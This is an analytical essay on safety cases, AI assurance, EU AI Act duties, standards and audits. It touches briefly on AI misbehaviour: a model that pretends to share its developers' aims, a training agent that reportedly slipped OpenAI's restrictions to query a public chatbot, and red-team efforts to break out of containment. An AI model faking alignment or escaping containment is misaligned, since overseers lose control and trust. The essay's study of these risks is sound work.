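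Unlike the hospital, the developer of a general-purpose model can't describe its context in a sentence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) still starts from the reasonable principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

It is less clear what that explanation would contain. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists 16 arguments that developers might use and rates each on how soon they could make it, how much confidence it could provide and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None received the top rating on all three. One of the highest-rated arguments relies on the model's written reasoning, which was unreliable in later experiments.

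Feakins and colleagues object that most assurance cases for frontier AI come too late. Developers finish a model, test it for dangerous abilities and argue that it is safe to release because they found none. An aircraft engine also has to pass tests, such as bird-strike tests, but engineers trust it mainly because of decisions they made while designing it. A comparable argument for an AI model would include the choice of training data and the developer's reasons for building the model as it did.

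Their own example covers two hazards, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims and a model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they list controls during development, at release and afterwards. The evidence comes from published research on AI safety in general, so the example shows how to lay out a case but doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. Because it covers only two hazards, its claim that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" would also need an argument that there are no others.

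They also acknowledge that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity of that outcome, and therefore the risk, seems infinite. They suggest the ALARP principle as a remedy, but ALARP requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If the benefit is infinite, the principle would require every possible measure. A developer still needs a way to compare such losses in finite terms, or a limit that somebody else has set.

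Bloomfield and Rushby raise related worries in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*. They think AI companies' safety frameworks draw the system boundary too narrowly and give too little detail about which risks are tolerable, and that the companies lack theories connecting test results to future behaviour. They recommend Assurance 2.0 partly because it makes such gaps visible, and they warn that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do. A company cannot make a method that justifies releasing a photo app adequate for a power station simply by doing more of it.

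### A pilot with government tenders

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* develops reusable templates for problems typical of AI. One template is for systems that a supplier may update without the owner's control. Another is for tasks without a known right answer, where the developers argue that a new system is no worse than the existing one.

The researchers tried the second template on a pilot in which a language model replaced one of two officials who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of officials were inconsistent 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.8 percent for an official paired with the model. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the new process.

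That conclusion is much too strong. A gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid in 200. The main problem, however, is that consistency is being used as a substitute for safety and fairness. If the official and the model are both biased towards large, familiar companies, they will agree and still treat small bidders unfairly.

The choice of limit is also questionable. The template limits how much worse the new process may be than the old one, but the researchers compared their 5 percent limit with the new process's own rate of 2.8 percent. They did not develop the ethical side of the argument, on the grounds that procurement policy already accepted the old process. One benefit of writing the case as explicit claims is that an outsider can find these weaknesses in a few minutes.

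### OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

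Feakins and colleagues would probably welcome the timing, since a case about training can still influence the model. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the case must cover training for alignment, containment and monitoring. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert, the training run stops automatically. The guidelines also require OpenAI to be ready to stop all affected runs when a new problem could invalidate the case.

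A containment claim such as "No agent in training can reach the internet" is fairly easy to test because it is precise and a single escape disproves it. This had happened shortly before OpenAI published the guidelines, when an agent got through a gap in the company's restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A claim that the model is aligned is much harder to confirm or disprove, so it would be risky to give the two claims a single overall verdict.

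In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also said it now trained frontier models without live internet access and had teams of its strongest models try to break out. A model has to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before its release to customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

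The post describes a process and is not a safety case. Outsiders could challenge a case only if OpenAI shared the claims, evidence and unresolved doubts for a particular model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the September guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but wasn't sure they would be enough. This is informed commentary on the plan, and a review would need access to a completed case.

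### The Nimrod and the conclusion chosen in advance

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence more than 30 years after the Nimrod entered service.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod safety case was full of errors. The people who worked on it assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the case as paperwork. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

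People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging this, and the Nimrod is the standard example. Ryan Greenblatt has made a similar objection to safety cases for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues report that he expects them to have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they would make researchers worse at judging the truth, and that he wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

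Feakins and colleagues reply that this describes "paper safety", a case that only approves what a company has already done. They think a good case collects evidence about risks from the start of a project, when it can still change the design. Their reply fits the Nimrod, whose safety case came decades too late to influence the original design. But even when the case starts early, a company that has spent a year on a model still has a strong incentive to find it safe.

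Another reply is to have someone independent challenge the case. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do the job properly. A reviewer therefore needs time, access and the power to say no, as well as formal independence. OpenAI's guidelines provide some of this. Someone other than the case's author must look for holes in the argument and write a "dissent report", and the training team must respond to it. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. However, all of these people work for OpenAI, which would lose money if the run were delayed.

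A third reply is to state defeaters explicitly. This helps a reviewer see which doubts the authors considered, but authors can fill a long list with doubts that are easy to answer. In the triage case, one entry about Saturday nights would matter more than ten about computer failures.

A more radical remedy is to write the opposite case. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases", and *Safety Cases* suggests that reviewers of advanced AI should consider a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has examined and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that considering both cases would fail. A dissent report already presents some of the opposing case.

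### Whether cases prevent accidents

Safety cases have been in use for six decades, but Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' complaint that there is no robust evidence of how well safety cases work in regulation. They write that industries adopt the method because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it is useful.

Such evidence is hard to get because British industries adopted safety cases while regulators were moving from detailed rules to general goals that companies could meet in their own way. The effect of the cases is therefore difficult to separate from that of the wider reform. The nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas did so after the Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire.

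Disasters are also rare. Suppose an industry has one every 20 years on average and introduces safety cases after the latest one. Even if the cases have no effect, the industry has a 61 percent chance of going the next ten years without another disaster, and the cases would then appear to have worked.

It would be much easier to test whether an assurance case helps reviewers find a fault. Researchers could give 60 reviewers the evidence for the triage tool, including a note that the nurses did the simulation on quiet mornings. Twenty would read it as an ordinary report, 20 as an assurance case, and 20 as an assurance case with instructions to argue that the tool is unsafe. If the last group noticed the quiet mornings most often, hospitals would have a good reason to pay someone to argue against their tools before using them.

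## Rules for models and rules for systems in law and standards

A hospital may choose to pay someone to argue against its own triage tool. A law or standard can make such scrutiny compulsory, but lawmakers and standards bodies must first decide whether to scrutinise the model, the system around it or the company that sells it.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets separate duties for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts (Annex I). The fraud score in the invented city would fall under Annex III. General-purpose models, such as the one behind a chatbot, are models that companies build many different products on.

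| | High-risk system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Only for the most capable models: assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
| Performance | Accuracy and robustness that suit the purpose | A record of how the developer trained, tested and evaluated the model |
| People | Someone must be able to oversee, overrule and stop the system | No equivalent duty |
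| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |

### Duties that borrow from machine safety

Under *Article 9* of the amended Act, the provider (the company that puts a high-risk system on the market) must reduce risks until the remaining risk from each hazard "is judged to be acceptable". It must also test the system against probabilistic thresholds it has set in advance.

The provider has to first remove a risk through design, then add safeguards against whatever it couldn't remove, and finally give users information and training. An engineer would recognise this order. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the same three steps in ISO 12100, a machinery standard. Anyone applying the standard should avoid a sharp edge if they can, and otherwise prefer a protective device to a warning sign.

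The robustness duty in Article 15 is also broader than the formula machine learning researchers use. It covers errors that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems, and it mentions backups and fail-safe plans. As written, the rules for high-risk systems are much closer to dependability engineering than most research on trustworthy AI is. But Article 9 sets no numerical thresholds and doesn't specify who judges the remaining risk, so in practice the provider usually will.

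The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information. In the invented city, families lost their benefit because of a letter in the wrong language, which a company that supplied only the fraud score could hardly have prevented. The city also has duties as the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. It must put competent people in charge of oversight and, as a public body, assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The city would notice the problem with the letter only if that assessment were thorough enough.

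The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The European Parliament and the Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for the listed uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, 28 months before the main duties on high-risk systems will begin.

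Some systems may stay exempt from the new duties for longer, because a provider that sells the first copy before the deadline can keep selling the same type afterwards unless the design changes. A dependability engineer would find this test odd, since an unchanged credit model can become dangerous when a bank starts using it on a different group of customers.

The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is only for convenience or efficiency. For example, an AI system that opens a lift's doors slightly early to save time is for convenience, although a mistake could cause a passenger to fall down the shaft. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, avoids this problem. Adler and Klaes point out that it calls a function "safety-related"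 if it could contribute to a dangerous failure, so steering qualifies even though its purpose is not safety. The EU rule may be stricter than it looks, since realistic failure modes can also make such a system high-risk, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss.

The Omnibus largely moves AI in machinery from the AI Act to the EU's machinery rules, which the Commission must amend by August 2028 to give consistent protection. This returns factory robots to the regulators who know machines best, while AI used in recruitment and benefits stays under the AI Act, whose methods come mostly from product safety.

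### An acceptable amount of discrimination

Many people doubt that those methods can protect fundamental rights. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* treats the emphasis on these rights as a distinctive feature of the European model, which is binding, whereas American guidance has so far been voluntary. Engineers have little practice in protecting them. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, who work mainly for the US Defense Department, write that much of the literature on safety and risk management isn't designed for risks that cause no direct physical harm.

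The legal objection to "acceptable residual risk" is that it implies an acceptable amount of discrimination. If a bank refuses a woman a loan because of her ethnicity, she has a legitimate complaint, even if the bank's model discriminates less often than its competitors' models. It is worse if the company that profits from the model decides how much discrimination is acceptable.

Defenders of the risk-based approach can answer that courts already weigh many rights against other interests, as when they let the police search a house. They can add that all lenders make some errors, so a rule without a limit gives an inspector nothing to measure. But a limit on errors doesn't give the bank permission to make them, so the bank could meet its limit and still owe the woman a remedy, just as an airline that meets its safety target has to compensate crash victims.

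The dispute continues even when lawmakers ban something outright. The Omnibus bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For a general image generator, the ban applies if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, so a regulator will still have to judge how often a filter may fail. The ban does at least apply to the whole system, since developers remain free to build a model capable of making the images.

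Product-safety methods seem to fit the parts of a right that someone can count, such as how many eligible families in each language group lose their benefit. Like hazard analysis, they can't settle whether the city should score families for fraud at all. Comparing error rates across ethnic groups also requires sensitive data about who belongs to which group. In exceptional cases, the AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect bias. The Omnibus extends this to deployers, so the city could check its own results as well as the supplier's.

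### Where the European standards stand

Standards are supposed to turn words like "acceptable" into criteria a company can check. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing them for the AI Act in a joint committee. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews each standard and may cite it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume the company complies with the law unless they find otherwise.

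EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the main standards to be ready. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). It covers how a provider organises its work. CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the standard as not yet harmonised, so it doesn't give the presumption of conformity.

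The standards on the system itself are further behind. The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. The draft on logging went out the same month, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives its planned publication date as 30 May 2027. That would leave about six months for the Commission to review the logging standard and for companies to adapt before the first duties begin. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists the standards on human oversight, bias and cybersecurity as still in development in July.

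To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the first round of comments goes well. Any comments from that round must wait for the next version. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members think the faster procedure could undermine consensus. A case before the European Ombudsman records earlier questions to the Commission about the committee's transparency and mix of experts. That mix matters more here than it would for a purely technical standard, because defining acceptable bias is a moral choice.

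### Management files and safety files

Outside the EU's programme, an organisation can choose from two groups of documents. The first covers responsible AI management. It includes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out how an organisation can govern, map, measure and manage its risks, and ISO/IEC 42001, which describes a management system that a company can have certified. The second covers functional safety, the reliability of protective functions. It is based on IEC 61508, which newer documents are meant to extend to AI.

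| Document | What the organisation has to produce | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Policies and roles, a description of each system's context, measurements and plans for dealing with risks | Published 2023, voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and management reviews | Published 2023 |
| IEC 61508 | A hazard analysis, requirements for each safety function and evidence that it meets them | Published, but written for conventional software |
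| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Nothing, since it is a report on using AI in or alongside safety functions | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Evidence for AI in safety functions, once it turns that report into requirements | In development in July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for AI in a road vehicle, and an argument that the AI meets them | Published 2024 as a specification, a step below a full standard |

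A company could produce all the documentation that ISO/IEC 42001 requires without stating how often its product may fail. Functional safety standards require such statements, at least for some faults, but they are of little use to the city, because a wrongly stopped payment isn't a machine malfunction. The city can therefore have many documents about how it manages a fraud score but no limit on how many families the score may harm.

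The error rates of machine learning also make functional safety requirements hard to meet. IEC 61508 assigns each safety function one of four integrity levels. At the highest level, the function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Adler and Klaes estimate that learned models for common classification tasks misclassify between one case in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual remedies.

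The standard's numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults. For ordinary software, its tables list what engineers should do at each level, but nobody has stated how effective those techniques have to be. A committee writing a similar table for machine learning would therefore have no required level of effectiveness to match. Adler and Klaes instead propose assurance cases, in which engineers have to argue why the measures they chose are enough for a particular system.

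### One requirement, two files

Human oversight appears in both families of rules but leads to very different documents. In the AI Act, *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it in a safe state. They should also "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, so the person overseeing the system tends to get the cases that those requirements have not resolved. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists data governance, accuracy and robustness among those requirements.

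Under NIST's framework, an organisation defines, assesses and documents its oversight processes. For the hospital's triage tool, that might mean a procedure that names the nurse in charge, a record of her training, and a date for reviewing both. These are useful, but they don't show how many of the tool's mistakes she catches.

A functional safety engineer who relies on a person has to treat that person as part of the safety function. For example, a warehouse might require that its robots and their supervisor together fail to protect a worker who steps in front of a robot no more than once in 1,000 such events. If the supervisor has a stop button and catches nine in ten of the robots' failures in time, the robots may fail once in 100 events, since 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If a test shows that the supervisor catches only half, the robots may fail only once in 500. The engineer's file has to contain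 that test or other evidence of how many failures the supervisor catches.

Article 14 of the AI Act can be read as requiring a measurement, because it says systems must be "effectively overseen", or only training material, because it says overseers should "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that responsibility for this bias is divided unevenly between provider and deployer. The provider can explain the danger on the screen, but a hospital that deploys the system decides how many patients each nurse has to see in an hour. No finished standard yet tells them which reading to follow, as the European standard on human oversight and the international standard ISO/IEC 42105 were both still in development in July 2026.

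The Act's rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images, is the closest it comes to an engineering requirement. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for the police and border control. This redundancy helps less if both people check the same blurred photograph.

### What the auditor looks at

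Requirements like these are worth more if an outsider checks them, but outsiders don't all check the same thing.

| Arrangement | What an outsider examines |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's management system |
| AI Act, listed uses | Usually nothing before release, because the provider assesses its own system |
| AI Act, regulated products | The system and the provider's quality management, where product law requires an outside check |
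| AI Act, general-purpose models | The model, if the Commission decides to evaluate it |
| White House accord | Apparently the company's internal controls |

The second row is the weakest for the harms that ethics researchers study. In the Omnibus, the only listed uses that can currently involve an outside assessment body are biometric ones, such as face recognition. A supplier of credit or fraud scores will check its own work, and a national authority may review it later.

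The newest arrangement is the accord that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls can find out whether a company follows its own procedures. Such an audit would have been useful at OpenAI before the break-in at Hugging Face, when teams failed to raise the alarm, but it wouldn't reveal whether a hospital is using the company's model safely.

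The EU also divides supervision between models and systems. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Its AI Office also supervises most systems built on such a model when the same corporate group makes both. If the hospital's supplier builds a triage tool on another company's model, the Commission is responsible for the model and a national authority for the tool. Each regulator could be satisfied with the part it supervises even if the combination is unsafe.

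Kapusta and colleagues describe how this happens inside one organisation. A security team tests a robot for familiar software weaknesses and finds none. A safety board confirms that the robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Neither considers that someone could stick a specially designed patch on a wall and make the robot's vision model steer it into danger. They propose a single assurance case for the whole system that combines the safety, security, legal and performance evidence, with a plan for rechecking it after changes. The Defense Department is well placed to insist on this because it can refuse to buy a system, an option that patients and benefit claimants don't have.

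### The supplier who can't foresee, the deployer who can't inspect

Several engineers also want civilian rules to cover the whole system. In *No Trust without regulation!*, Terrier (2023) argues that nobody can certify any level of safety without regulation and standards. Like Khlaaf, he wants developers to specify the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. He adds that engineers generally can't trace the settings of a neural network back to a requirement, whereas they can trace the values in a conventional program. Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to encourage or require external checks.

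The practical objection to such rules is that nobody can follow them. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee that a hospital will use it for triage while half the nurses are ill. The hospital knows about the nurses but can't examine the model, and the supplier may change it without warning. If the law makes the hospital responsible, the hospital has to vouch for a model it can't examine. If the law makes the developer responsible for every use, the developer will either forbid most uses or ignore the rule.

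Adler and Klaes propose dividing the safety argument among three parties. The supplier of a component makes a safety claim that holds under stated assumptions, the manufacturer shows that its system meets those assumptions, and the operator argues that its own use is safe. In their example, an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat. The supplier can claim that the camera will detect workers if their clothes let enough heat through, and the factory can meet that condition by restricting what they wear. The supplier can therefore make its claim without visiting the factory, which doesn't need to understand the camera's software.

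The city could use the same method. The supplier might promise that the model wrongly flags at most 5 percent of eligible families in any language group, as long as the income records are less than a month old. The city would have to update its records every month. If it fell three months behind, the promise would lapse, and the city would know it. The supplier would have to make a new promise for each new version of the model.

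EU law requires part of this exchange. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, size, input and output formats, and the origin of its data, but not error rates or known ways of failing. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risks.

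The Omnibus strengthened a different rule, in *Article 25*. A hospital that turns a general-purpose system into a triage tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider now has to tell the hospital about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing, which is very close to what an engineer would ask for. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the hospital with all of a provider's duties but none of this information. Another paragraph of the article requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but it isn't clear how much a supplier that has opted out would still have to include in it.

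Sharing more information also has drawbacks. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) warns that suppliers may withhold their products from hospitals and similar customers if the duties look uncertain or excessive. Suppliers also have trade secrets to protect. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or gave input to the series that includes his paper. He favours flexible principles with worked examples, and the AI Office may publish voluntary model contracts. A promise about error rates under stated conditions would reveal fewer secrets than the training data would, so it may be the easiest thing to ask for.

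Contracts work less well for AI agents. Schnurr describes agents that call a search engine or another outside service while running. The company behind that service may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system, and it has no reason to sign a contract. A hospital whose agent looks up drug doses online would have to treat the results like output from any other component that nobody vouches for, by limiting the agent to a few medical databases or having a pharmacist check each dose.
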